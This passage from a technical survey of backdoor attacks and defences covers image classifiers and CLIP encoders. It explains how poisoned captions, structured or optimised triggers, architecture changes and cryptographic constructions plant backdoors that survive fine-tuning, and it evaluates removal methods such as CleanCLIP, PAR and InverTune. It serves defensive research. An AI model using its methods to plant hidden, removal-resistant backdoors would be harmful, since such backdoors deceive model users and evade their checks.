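| I-BAU | 2.9 | 100 | 100 | 94.0 | 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 100 | 78.9 | 72.2 | 97.9 |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7 | 100 | 99.9 | 85.5 | 90.4 |
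| BTI-DBF | 1.5 | 100 | 99.8 | 68.6 | 100 |
| Path-aware minimisation | 2.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 8.3 |

Feature Shift Tuning had the lowest ASR of any practical defence before the test, but its backdoors returned almost completely. Backdoors recovered less in some cases on the larger ResNet-50, where BadNets returned to only 17.9% ASR in the model defended with I-BAU, and Label-Consistent to 18.0% in the one defended with FT-SAM. The clean ResNet-50 stayed below 5%.

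An attacker usually can't train someone else's defended model. The danger is greater when a user later fine-tunes the model on data from a source the attacker can reach.

Newer work also finds that a little training can restore a removed backdoor. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (2026) tested methods that edit a CIFAR-10 network when the defender knows 10% of the poisoned images. Editing reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 1.5–7.8%, but a single training step brought it back to 76–100%, while a clean model stayed at 1–2%. An edit to a middle layer took five steps to undo. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) reports that the ASR in a language model rose from 0% to 100% after one epoch on five poisoned examples.

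### Why backdoors return quickly, and path-aware minimisation

Wei and colleagues had found that plain fine-tuning moves the weights in the right direction but stops too early. Min and colleagues examined the same kind of straight line, from the backdoored weights $W_0$ to the defended ones. For the existing defences, the attack success rate rose above 20% on the half of the line nearer $W_0$. With exact purification, the trigger stayed inactive until the interpolated weights were more than 80% $W_0$. Min and colleagues conclude that most defences stop too close to the region where the trigger works, so a little training can move the weights back into it.

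Path-aware minimisation pushes the weights further along this line. It trains on clean images and on images with triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, all with correct labels:

$$\min_W\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f_{W+\rho\, d}(x),\, y\right)\right], \qquad d = \frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|_2}$$

At each step, the method temporarily moves the current weights $W$ a distance $\rho$ back towards the backdoored model. It computes the gradient there, where the trigger works better, and uses that gradient to update $W$. FT-SAM also computes its gradient at temporarily altered weights, but it moves them in the direction that most increases the clean loss.

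On CIFAR-10, the method lowered average clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. The paper says that the average ASR after relearning stays below 4.5% on all three datasets, but its results for Tiny-ImageNet show an average of 7.5%, and 14.3% for the SSBA attack. Clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. The researchers used different values of $\rho$ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. They report that performance changes little once $\rho$ exceeds 0.3, and suggest choosing $\rho$ based on clean accuracy.

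In tests on a vision transformer, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* found the method unreliable against Refool, SIG and Narcissus. The paper's own method, BI-BAU, left an average attack success rate of 12.5% after relearning and was the only defence that withstood the paper's adaptive attacks.

### Altered triggers

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for traces of the backdoor inside defended models. They picked out the neurons that respond most to the trigger in the backdoored model $A$, then compared their activations in the defended model $D$ and a clean model $C$. If $S_{D,A}$ is the similarity between the activations of $D$ and $A$ in one layer, the backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

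$$\frac{S_{D,A} - S_{C,A}}{S_{A,A} - S_{C,A}}$$

A value of 1 means these neurons behave as they did before the defence, and 0 means they behave as in a clean model. For example, if the similarity to the backdoored model is 0.4 for the clean model and 0.85 for the defended one, the value is (0.85 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.75.

The coefficient stayed high in many models whose ASR was near zero, especially after Feature Shift Tuning. That method starts from a random last layer, which could disconnect the trigger's features from the attacker's class without erasing them. This would also explain why the backdoors it removed returned so easily.

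Zhu and colleagues then searched for one small change to the trigger that would make it work again on all triggered images. With full access to the defended CIFAR-10 models, they raised the average ASR by 77 percentage points. Small changes to an image can also fool clean networks, so the comparison with never-backdoored models matters more. The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over attacks and defences.

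| Network and dataset | Full access: never backdoored | Full access: defended | Queries only: never backdoored | Queries only: defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreAct-ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 93.9 | 57.0 | 59.9 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, Tiny-ImageNet | 39.8 | 71.0 | 14.0 | 40.8 |
| PreAct-ResNet18, GTSRB | 53.3 | 67.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| VGG19-BN, CIFAR-10 | 68.8 | 85.2 | 43.6 | 51.0 |

On CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18, the attack worked almost as well on models that had no backdoor to reactivate. The evidence for a surviving backdoor is much stronger on Tiny-ImageNet.

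Min and colleagues instead computed a separate change for each triggered image. These changes raised the attack success rate on defended models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. Their first version also fooled clean models, so they added a penalty for changes that worked on a model repaired by exact purification. The low success on clean models is therefore partly a result of this penalty, although the changes must still exploit some difference between defended and clean models.

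Training against altered triggers isn't a reliable defence. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports that after such training on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 95% for BadNets, WaNet and Blended. Adding random noise to every input also works poorly. In a test by Zhu and colleagues, noise that lowered clean accuracy to about 70% or less still left ASRs between 57% and 75%.

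A defence can stop an altered trigger from producing the attacker's class, yet the model may still misclassify the image. On traffic signs, Dunnett and colleagues found that Shared Adversarial Unlearning resisted reactivation slightly better than their invertible masks or FT-SAM, but all three classified about the same number of altered images correctly.

### Backdoors that gradients can't change

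An attacker who controls training can plant backdoors that are much harder to remove. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* describes one that works with any classifier and relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that overrides the classifier's answer when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.

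The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If they do, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. Trigger inversion therefore fails, because finding a working trigger would mean forging a signature.

A backdoor can be an extra network component that activates only when an input contains a valid signature. Fine-tuning on clean data fails to remove most natural versions of this backdoor. Clean inputs never contain a valid signature, so the component's output neuron stays inactive and the gradients for the weights behind it are zero. The rest of the network can train normally while the backdoor stays intact. However, someone who inspects the network may notice the extra component, and pruning neurons that are inactive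 on clean inputs might disconnect it.

The paper also proves, without any cryptographic assumption, that any network can be made immune to gradient descent. The attacker puts three copies of the network side by side and adds an output neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing any one weight can affect only one copy, so the majority vote stays the same. The derivative of the output with respect to every weight is therefore zero, so gradient descent changes nothing, whatever the data or loss. The defender could easily notice this, because fine-tuning wouldn't change the weights at all. The proof also doesn't cover defences that alter many weights at once without using gradients.

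Other constructions in the paper hide the backdoor even from someone who can see all the weights and the training data. One uses a network whose hidden neurons compute $\cos(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b))$, where the weights $g$ are random and training changes only the output layer. The attacker draws each $g$ so that its inner product with a secret vector $s$ is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding $s$ to the input then shifts each cosine by half a turn:

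$$\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g,x+s\rangle+b)\right) \approx -\cos\left(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+b)\right)$$

Every feature changes sign, which reverses the classification. Telling these weights apart from ordinary random ones would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem as hard as certain lattice problems used in post-quantum cryptography. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons relies on the hardness of sparse principal component analysis.

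The paper leaves open whether these fully hidden backdoors can also survive gradient descent. Its results rule out any guarantee that fine-tuning removes every backdoor, but they don't show that fine-tuning fails against ordinary poisoning. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends cryptographic undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes other constructions, which rely on program obfuscation, as still far from practical.

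### Removal without detection

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a defender may be able to remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. An accurate model gives good answers on most random inputs, so a defender who knows how the correct answers relate to one another can work out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs.

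Suppose the correct output is a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input, chosen so that each point alone is uniformly random. If the points lie 2 and 3 units away and the model outputs 10 and 12, the line gives 6 at the suspicious input. Even if the attacker has rigged the model to output 50 there, this doesn't affect the result, because the defender doesn't query the model at that input. Repeating this with other points and taking the median protects against occasional wrong outputs.

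This method needs no labelled data, but extrapolation magnifies the model's errors. To give an answer accurate to within $\delta$, the basic version needs a model accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs, where $n$ is the number of input values. With $n = 100$ and $\delta = 1$, the model's error must be below 0.0005 on most inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues reduce this loss of accuracy for data with harmless noise, and extend the method to polynomials, where errors grow quickly with the degree.

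A defender can also produce a whole clean model when the labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function. Such a function takes a string of +1s and −1s and returns a weighted sum of products of those values, where none of the non-zero weights is small. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The defender queries the suspect model to find which products matter, then estimates their weights from trusted labelled data. The attacker has no influence over the resulting model.

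The guarantees assume a known distribution of inputs, which is uniform for the linear and Fourier-heavy cases. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some such restriction is necessary, because for arbitrary data, querying the suspect model is in general no better than learning from fresh labelled examples. Photographs aren't uniformly distributed, and their labels aren't known to follow any of these simple functions, so the method doesn't yet offer a way to repair an ordinary image classifier.

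### Backdoors in the architecture

A backdoor may survive even if all the weights are discarded and the network is retrained. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, put the backdoor in the network's structure by adding a connection from the input image to a late layer. Fixed operations on this connection produce almost nothing for ordinary images, but for a small checkerboard they produce a signal large enough to overwhelm the network's other activations. Since the connection has no trainable weights, retraining can't remove it directly.

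On CIFAR-10, the altered network classified 80.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network. On images with the trigger, its accuracy fell to 10.0%, which is chance level. The researchers then reset all the weights and trained the network on celebrity faces. The trigger again reduced accuracy to chance, and in one example the network classified every triggered face as Will Smith. Backdoors stored in the weights disappeared after the same reset and retraining.

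This attacker can't choose which wrong answer the network gives, because that depends on the new weights. A test that measures attack success rate (ASR) for one target class could therefore miss the backdoor, but measuring accuracy on triggered images would reveal it. If ordinary images set off the detector during training, the network can also learn to cancel the detector's signal.

The extra connection is visible in the model's code, and Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest rejecting architectures that have one. Inspection is harder for networks designed by automated search, which often have irregular connections. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* describes newer versions that can leak or change other users' outputs when the system processes their inputs in the same batch. If the model is described as using a standard architecture, a defender can load its weights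 into a trusted implementation, which leaves out any added connection.

### Tests beyond ASR

Most of these tests require the trigger, so the defender has to run them on similar models with planted backdoors, including overlay and clean-label attacks. The defender applies the chosen defence to these models and compares them with a model that never had a backdoor. Four tests are useful:

- **Relearning.** Train both models on the same small, partly poisoned set and compare how quickly the ASR rises. If the clean model learns the trigger just as fast, the test uses too much poison to reveal anything.
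- **A new last layer.** Freeze the features and train only a new classifier on them. When *Forgetting by Rewriting* did this with a partly poisoned dataset and a network repaired by SalUn, an unlearning method, the ASR returned to between 79% and 100%.
- **Altered triggers.** Run the same search on both models and look at the difference in ASR. A high ASR on the defended model alone may only reflect ordinary sensitivity to small changes.
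- **Robust accuracy.** Measure this both before and after the other tests.

The defender can inspect the suspect model's architecture and check whether any large group of weights has zero gradient on clean data. Zero gradients can have innocent causes, such as inactive neurons, but fine-tuning won't repair the parts of the network that have them.

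## Fine-tuning defences for CLIP and other image-text encoders

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from images and their captions and can compare any image with any text, whereas an image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the web. Few users could repeat that training, so fine-tuning is the obvious way to repair a copy they don't trust. This usually takes between 50,000 and 250,000 clean examples, many more than a small classifier needs.

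### How a few captions plant a backdoor

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers scaled to a norm of 1. Training takes a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs and minimises a contrastive loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_j,T_j\rangle/t)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/t)} + \sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle I_k,T_k\rangle/t)}{\sum_{j}\exp(\langle I_j,T_k\rangle/t)}\right)$$

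Here $I_j$ and $T_j$ are the embeddings of image $j$ and its caption, and their inner product measures how similar they are. The temperature $t$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The first sum compares each image with every caption in the batch, and the second compares each caption with every image. In a batch of two pairs, if an image's similarity divided by $t$ is 2 for its own caption and 0 for the other, the first fraction is 0.88. If the values were 4 and 0, the fraction would be 0.98 and the loss would be lower. Training therefore moves the embeddings of matching images and captions together and pushes mismatched ones apart.

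To classify an image, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the caption closest to the image. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images.

An attacker who wants the model to classify any image with a certain patch as a banana adds that patch to some random training images and replaces their captions with "a photo of a banana". The images might show trains, dogs or kitchens and have only the patch in common, so the easiest way for the model to match them to their captions is to associate the patch with bananas.

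Very few poisoned pairs are enough to plant a backdoor. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) trained models from scratch on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned web images. With 75 poisoned pairs, or one in 40,000, the attack success rate (ASR) on ImageNet images was 95.3%, and with 1,500 it was 99.9%. A clean-label version, which put the patch only on images whose captions already mentioned bananas, had an ASR of 83.6%.

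In a poisoned model, the trigger almost completely overrides the rest of the image. Bansal and colleagues added a Blended trigger to 500 images and measured the squared distance between each image's embeddings with and without the trigger, which can range from 0 to 4. The average was 0.4 in a clean model and 1.62 in the poisoned model, where the triggered images also formed a cluster of their own.

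### CleanCLIP

The simplest repair is to continue training on clean pairs with the same contrastive loss. It barely works because the clean pairs never contain the trigger, and plain fine-tuning of classifiers has the same problem. When Bansal and colleagues tried this with 100,000 clean pairs, the ASR of BadNets fell only from 99.9% to 99.8%.

Their method, CleanCLIP, adds a second loss that trains each encoder separately, and minimises the weighted sum

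$$\lambda_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

The self-supervised loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$ has the same form as the contrastive one, but it compares images with images and captions with captions. It trains the model to match each image with a distorted copy of itself, and each caption with a copy in which some words are changed. The backdoor links a trigger in the images to particular text, so training the image encoder on images alone should weaken that link. Both weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, are 1 by default.

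The table gives ASRs in per cent from the main tests. The two columns for a single loss used 100,000 pairs.

| Attack | No defence | Contrastive loss only | Self-supervised loss only | CleanCLIP, 10,000 pairs | CleanCLIP, 50,000 pairs | CleanCLIP, 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9 | 99.8 | 0.9 | 53.0 | 50.3 | 10.5 |
| Blended | 99.5 | 99.0 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| WaNet | 99.2 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
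| Label-Consistent | 83.6 | 70.1 | 0.9 | 27.5 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 18.9 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 18.5 | 18.6 | 18.5 |

The self-supervised loss removes the backdoor, but used alone it reduces accuracy by a third because it doesn't keep images close to their captions. The contrastive loss keeps them close, which prevents this drop.

More clean data helped against the two patch attacks, but it also meant more training, as in the classifier tests. Every run lasted ten epochs with batches of 64, so the model got about 1,600 updates with 10,000 pairs and 15,600 with 100,000.

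An accuracy of 19% is low because 3 million pairs is a small training set for CLIP. Bansal and colleagues therefore also poisoned OpenAI's own model, which has a zero-shot accuracy of 59.6%, by fine-tuning it on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned. This gave an ASR of 94.6%. CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs cut the ASR to 17% and left accuracy at 57%. The reduction is useful, but it does not fully remove the backdoor.

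Heavier poisoning made CleanCLIP less effective, the opposite of what happened with plain fine-tuning on classifiers. With 75, 300 and 1,500 poisoned pairs, the ASR after cleaning was 2.4%, 3.7% and 7.7%. With 1,500 poisoned pairs in a smaller training set of 500,000, the ASR was 24.7%, and raising $\lambda_2$ to 8 lowered it to 14%.

### Other clean data

Clean pairs from a different source also worked, but the results varied a lot between attacks. Bansal and colleagues used 100,000 pairs from either MSCOCO, a set of everyday photographs with written captions, or SBU Captions, which comes from the photo site Flickr. The average ASR fell to 9.8% with MSCOCO and 6.9% with SBU. BadNets ended at 29.3% with MSCOCO and 2.5% with SBU, while Blended ended at 0% and 19.7%, respectively.

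Average accuracy fell from 18.9% to 15.1% with both. Bansal and colleagues call this drop minor, but the model lost a fifth of its accuracy. They attribute the drop to the mismatch between datasets. Their learning rate could be just as responsible, since it was 50 times higher than in the main tests.

Someone who only needs a classifier can use labelled images instead of captions. The researchers fine-tuned the image encoder on 50 labelled images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The ASR was at most 0.2% for all four attacks, and accuracy rose to about 41% because the model now had labels for the task. With five images per class, the ASR was 0%, but accuracy was 12.7%, below the zero-shot figure. Fine-tuning had probably erased much of what the encoder learned in pretraining, including the backdoor.

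The defence only works if it trains the whole encoder. When Bansal and colleagues froze the poisoned encoder and trained a linear classifier on top of it with clean ImageNet data, the attack success rate (ASR) was 89.8%. When they applied CleanCLIP to the encoder first, the ASR was 3.7%. Sha and colleagues found the same pattern with backdoored encoders for small images. This matters because training a small classifier on frozen CLIP features is common and takes little compute.

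### Stronger pretraining makes the backdoor harder to remove

CleanCLIP's main tests used models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone. Several later versions of CLIP also pretrain with a self-supervised loss because it improves accuracy. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether CleanCLIP still works on such models.

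They trained one model per recipe on 3 million pairs and another on 6 million, with BadNets patches on 0.05% of the images. All four models had an ASR above 99%. They then ran CleanCLIP on 100,000 clean pairs for 20 epochs, with at least eight learning rates, and measured accuracy and ASR after every epoch. They counted a model as clean if its ASR was 5% or less. The table gives the accuracy before cleaning and the best accuracy of any clean model, in per cent.

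| Pretraining data | Contrastive loss only | Contrastive and self-supervised loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | 16.0 → 16.5 | 17.0 → 14.2 |
| 6 million pairs | 23.8 → 24.0 | 23.9 → 13.1 |

With the stronger recipe, removing the backdoor reduced the larger model's accuracy by 45%. Verma and colleagues also found a gap between the recipes when they poisoned OpenAI's finished model by fine-tuning it. Cleaning then reduced accuracy by 17% if they had poisoned it with the contrastive loss alone, and by 33% if they had used both losses. With a vision transformer as the image encoder, accuracy fell by 30% even with the contrastive loss alone, and by 41% with both.

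The reason for this is less clear. One possibility is that CleanCLIP relies on a self-supervised loss that these models were already trained on. The encoder learned to satisfy that loss while the poison was still in the data, so applying it again may change the encoder little. Bansal and colleagues report a consistent result. When they used both losses to pretrain on poisoned data, the model still learned the backdoor in three of four attacks, with ASRs between 88% and 99%.

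Verma and colleagues tested this by adding a third loss to the cleaning step that trained the encoder to sort images into 1,000 groups. It didn't help, and they conclude that the stronger recipe plants the backdoor more firmly. That doesn't quite follow, since the third loss may just be bad at removing backdoors. Cleaning also failed with twice as much clean data, five times as many epochs, heavy regularisation, or shrinking the weights and adding noise beforehand.

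These figures overstate how well CleanCLIP would work in practice, because the researchers picked the best model by its ASR, which a real defender would not have when deciding when to stop training. For models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, accuracy stayed high and the ASR kept falling, so a defender could train for as long as their resources allowed and keep the last model. With the stronger recipe, the good models appeared partway through, and further training could lower accuracy and bring the backdoor back.

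Verma and colleagues recommend pretraining with the contrastive loss alone and accepting slightly lower accuracy. This is reasonable advice for someone training a model on web data, but someone who downloads a pretrained model can't choose how it was trained.

### A few poisoned pairs in the clean set

Because nobody can check 100,000 pairs perfectly, Verma and colleagues repeated the cleaning with five poisoned pairs among the 100,000, which is still a tenth of the poisoning rate in the pretraining data. For models pretrained with the contrastive loss alone, the lowest ASR without a loss of accuracy was about 30–50%. With the stronger pretraining recipe, the 6-million-pair model reached an ASR below 5% only after losing about 80% of its accuracy, and the 3-million-pair model's ASR never fell below 90%.

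The paper correctly concludes that poisoning can still be reduced in the simpler models under these conditions, but the backdoor still works a third of the time. Five in 100,000 is also a far lower rate than the eight in 1,000 that made I-BAU fail on a classifier.

### Triggers that resist CleanCLIP

The trigger patterns may have helped CleanCLIP. Its BadNets patch and Blended overlay both consisted of random noise. In *Perturb and Recover*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2024) replaced the noise with structured patterns: thin coloured stripes, faint triangles, or the word "Watermarked" in red across the image. Watermarks are common in web images, so a watermark trigger would hardly stand out.

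They poisoned OpenAI's models by fine-tuning them on about 400,000 image-text pairs, 2,000 of which carried the trigger, then cleaned the models with 250,000 other pairs. CleanCLIP did much worse against most of the new patterns, as the table below shows.

CleanCLIP works against noise triggers but not striped ones, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the distortions used in its self-supervised loss are the reason. The loss trains the encoder to give an image and its distorted copy similar embeddings, so the encoder learns to ignore the distortion. If the trigger resembles one of the distortions, the encoder learns to ignore the trigger as well.

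A simple test supports them. When they added stripes to CleanCLIP's list of distortions, the ASR of the striped overlay fell from 61.8% to 0.1%, while the watermark's fell only from 42.4% to 34.6%. So CleanCLIP can remove a trigger if the defender guesses the right kind of pattern, but this is of limited use because the attacker chooses the pattern.

They also claim that CleanCLIP's extra self-supervised loss contributes nothing, and that CleanCLIP removes backdoors only when the learning rate is high enough to damage the model. This looks right for the striped patch. Raising the loss's weight as high as 1,000 hardly changed the ASR, while a higher learning rate cut it from 62.3% to 16.8% and lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%. But the claim is too strong in general, because adding the loss cut BadNets' ASR from 99.8% to 10.5% in Bansal and colleagues' tests, with little change in accuracy.

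### Perturb and Recover

Their own method, PAR, uses no strong distortions. It pushes the embeddings away from those of the poisoned model and relies on the contrastive loss to keep the model useful. For a batch $B$ of clean pairs, it first measures how far the image embeddings have moved:

$$S_\phi = \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{n}\|\phi(x_n)-\phi_P(x_n)\|_2^2$$

where $\phi$ is the image encoder in training and $\phi_P$ is the frozen, poisoned one. $S_\psi$ is the same for the text encoder. The full loss is

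$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{PERT}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{I}[S_\phi\le\tau]\,S_\phi + \mathbb{I}[S_\psi\le\tau]\,S_\psi\right)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the distance is at most the threshold $\tau$, and 0 otherwise. Training therefore first moves the embeddings away from the old ones, which raises the contrastive loss. Once both distances exceed $\tau$, only the contrastive loss remains and accuracy recovers. If the embeddings drift back within $\tau$, training pushes them away again.

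PAR is similar to Distance-Driven Detoxification, but it measures distance between embeddings rather than weights. It also moves the embeddings a long way. Singh and colleagues set $\tau$ to 2.15, while two embeddings at right angles have a squared distance of 2. Anyone who has built something on the old embeddings would have to retrain it.

However, training could meet this objective without removing the backdoor. CLIP's predictions depend only on the similarities between image and caption embeddings. If training rotated both sets of embeddings in the same way, the distance would be large, but every similarity would stay the same, including the one between the trigger and the banana caption. The loss doesn't rule this out, though the results suggest that it doesn't usually happen.

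The table shows the ASR (%) after cleaning for OpenAI's CLIP with two image encoders, ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer). Before cleaning, the ASR was 50.9% for the noise overlay on ViT-B/32 and above 85% in every other case.

| Trigger | ResNet-50: CleanCLIP | ResNet-50: PAR | ViT-B/32: CleanCLIP | ViT-B/32: PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, noise (BadNets) | 14.5 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 0.1 |
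| Patch, stripes | 62.3 | 42.4 | 86.8 | 50.1 |
| Overlay, noise (Blended) | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Overlay, stripes | 61.8 | 0.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Overlay, triangles | 48.7 | 10.3 | 91.4 | 15.9 |
| Overlay, watermark text | 42.4 | 18.1 | 62.9 | 37.3 |

PAR beat or nearly matched CleanCLIP in every case, and both left accuracy about four or five points below the poisoned model's. But PAR didn't remove the striped-patch backdoor from either network, and its results against that backdoor varied between runs, with a standard deviation of six points on ResNet-50.

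Part of PAR's advantage comes from its learning-rate schedule, which starts high. Against the striped overlay on ResNet-50, PAR reduced the ASR to 0.1% with its own schedule but only to 25.4% with CleanCLIP's, which is still far lower than CleanCLIP's 61.8%. The paper says that the schedule has little effect, but its own results contradict this.

Classification ASR also understates how much of the backdoor survives. Singh and colleagues also tested the model on finding captions for MSCOCO images, counting the attack as successful if the target caption appeared among the top five. After PAR, the triangle trigger on ViT-B/32 had an ASR of 15.9% in classification but 91.5% in caption search. The banana caption no longer ranked first for most images, but it was still near the top.

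Even when the attack failed, models often matched triggered images to the wrong caption. With the striped overlay on ResNet-50, the model fine-tuned with PAR ranked the correct caption first for 44.0% of clean images and 27.9% of triggered ones. The stripes are faint, with a weight of 3%, so they probably don't hide much of the picture.

PAR also lowered the accuracy of a clean ResNet-50 CLIP, from 59.6% to 54.3%. On the larger ViT-L/14, it removed the striped-patch backdoor completely but lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 65.8%.

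### Synthetic pairs and a contaminated clean set

Checking PAR's clean set of 250,000 pairs would cost about $42,000 at the rates assumed earlier for the small team, though captions probably take longer to check than labels.

Smaller sets worked less well. On ResNet-50, Singh and colleagues reduced the attack success rate of the striped patch to 42.4% with 250,000 pairs, 56.0% with 100,000 and 76.8% with 50,000. The striped overlay was easier to remove, and its success rate fell to 13.4% with 50,000 pairs. Accuracy was about 48% with either of the smaller sets, compared with 53% with the full set.

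They therefore tried SynthCLIP, a set of captions with images from a text-to-image model. The results below are for ViT-B/32, in per cent.

| Clean set | Striped patch: ASR | Striped patch: accuracy | Watermark text: ASR | Watermark text: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 99.1 | 59.8 | 99.8 | 59.3 |
| 250,000 real pairs | 50.1 | 54.4 | 37.3 | 56.1 |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 15.9 | 50.0 | 5.9 | 49.5 |
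| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 3.7 | 48.0 | 5.2 | 49.3 |

The synthetic pairs removed far more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy by roughly 10 to 12 points, about twice as much as the real pairs did. Wei and colleagues saw a similar pattern on classifiers, where unfamiliar images moved the weights further. Synthetic data may not be inherently better at removing backdoors. When Singh and colleagues varied $\tau$ on ResNet-50, real and synthetic pairs gave similar trade-offs between ASR and accuracy, with slightly lower accuracy for the synthetic ones. Caption search on clean images did not get worse, perhaps because SynthCLIP has better captions.

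PAR also remained fairly effective when some of the fine-tuning data was poisoned. With 50 poisoned pairs among the 250,000, it cut the ASR of the striped overlay on ResNet-50 from 95.6% to 10.7%, with an accuracy of 50.8%. With fully clean data, the ASR was 0.1%. The share of poisoned pairs was four times the share that severely weakened CleanCLIP in Verma and colleagues' test. But the striped overlay is one of the triggers PAR removes most easily. The striped patch would be a fairer test, because it is hard for PAR to remove even with clean data.

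### BadCLIP

Unlike the attacks above, BadCLIP (2024) optimises its trigger patch on the target CLIP model, so that the model embeds triggered images near the target caption. It is also designed to keep the poisoned model's weights close to the originals. Clean fine-tuning presumably then has little to correct, since the model already fits clean pairs about as well as before. The attacker needs access to the model, so the attack is available to someone who uploads a poisoned copy of CLIP but not to someone who only posts images online.

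BadCLIP's attack success rate after CleanCLIP depends heavily on how the defence is tuned. The rate was 89.6% with the BadCLIP paper's settings, but Singh and colleagues retuned CleanCLIP and got 40.1% with almost the same accuracy. PAR did only a little better, at 30.4%.

*InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports its own comparison, with "mushroom" as the target and 0.3% poisoning. On ResNet-50, BadCLIP had an ASR of 98.4% with no defence, 86.0% after plain fine-tuning, 75.2% after CleanCLIP and 17.8% after PAR. CleanerCLIP, a variant of CleanCLIP that changes the captions more carefully, reduced the ASR to 21.2%.

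Singh and colleagues report an ASR of 18.2% after cleaning ViT-B/32 with PAR, while Sun and colleagues report 76.4%. One likely reason is that Singh and colleagues optimised the BadCLIP patch on ViT-B/32 but then poisoned the model with their ordinary recipe instead of BadCLIP's own training procedure. If so, their attack was weaker, and 76.4% is the better guide to what a capable attacker could do.

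### InverTune

In InverTune, Sun and colleagues use trigger inversion, as Neural Cleanse does, but they identify the attack's target before searching for the trigger. Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for every class in turn, which would be slow even with 1,000 classes, and CLIP has no fixed list of classes.

They compute one perturbation that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible, without aiming at any particular answer. In a backdoored model, the errors pile up on the attacker's target. InverTune picks the class whose share of the answers rises most:

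$$y_t = \arg\max_{y}\left(P_{\text{adv}}(y)-P_{\text{clean}}(y)\right)$$

where $P_{\text{adv}}$ and $P_{\text{clean}}$ are the shares with and without the perturbation. In their example, "mushroom" rose by 97%. The runner-up was "agaric", a kind of mushroom, at 2%.

The second step reconstructs a trigger for that class, as a mask and a pattern. The search pulls the altered image's embedding towards the target caption, and penalises large masks, visible changes and large shifts from the original image's embedding. The reconstructed trigger doesn't have to look like the real one, as long as it activates the same neurons.

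In the last step, the defender finds the layers whose activations change most when the reconstructed trigger appears, then the most affected neurons in them, and trains only those:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tune}} = \sum_{i}\|a^i_{\text{clean}}-a^i_{\text{triggered}}\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|\text{sim}(x,y)-\text{sim}_{\text{orig}}(x,y)\|_2^2$$

The first term makes each neuron's activation $a^i$ the same with and without the trigger. The second keeps the similarity between clean images and their text the same as in the original model. Without the second term, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

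The method used 50,000 ImageNet images, about a tenth as many as the other defences in the comparison got, and the last step needed a single batch of 64. It cut BadCLIP's ASR to 0.5% and lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 55.3%. For the five other attacks, the ASR was at most about 1%. The method also worked on three other image encoders, although ViT-B/16 lost seven points of accuracy. When Sun and colleagues skipped the reconstruction step and trained against the first perturbation, BadCLIP still had an ASR of 54.3%.

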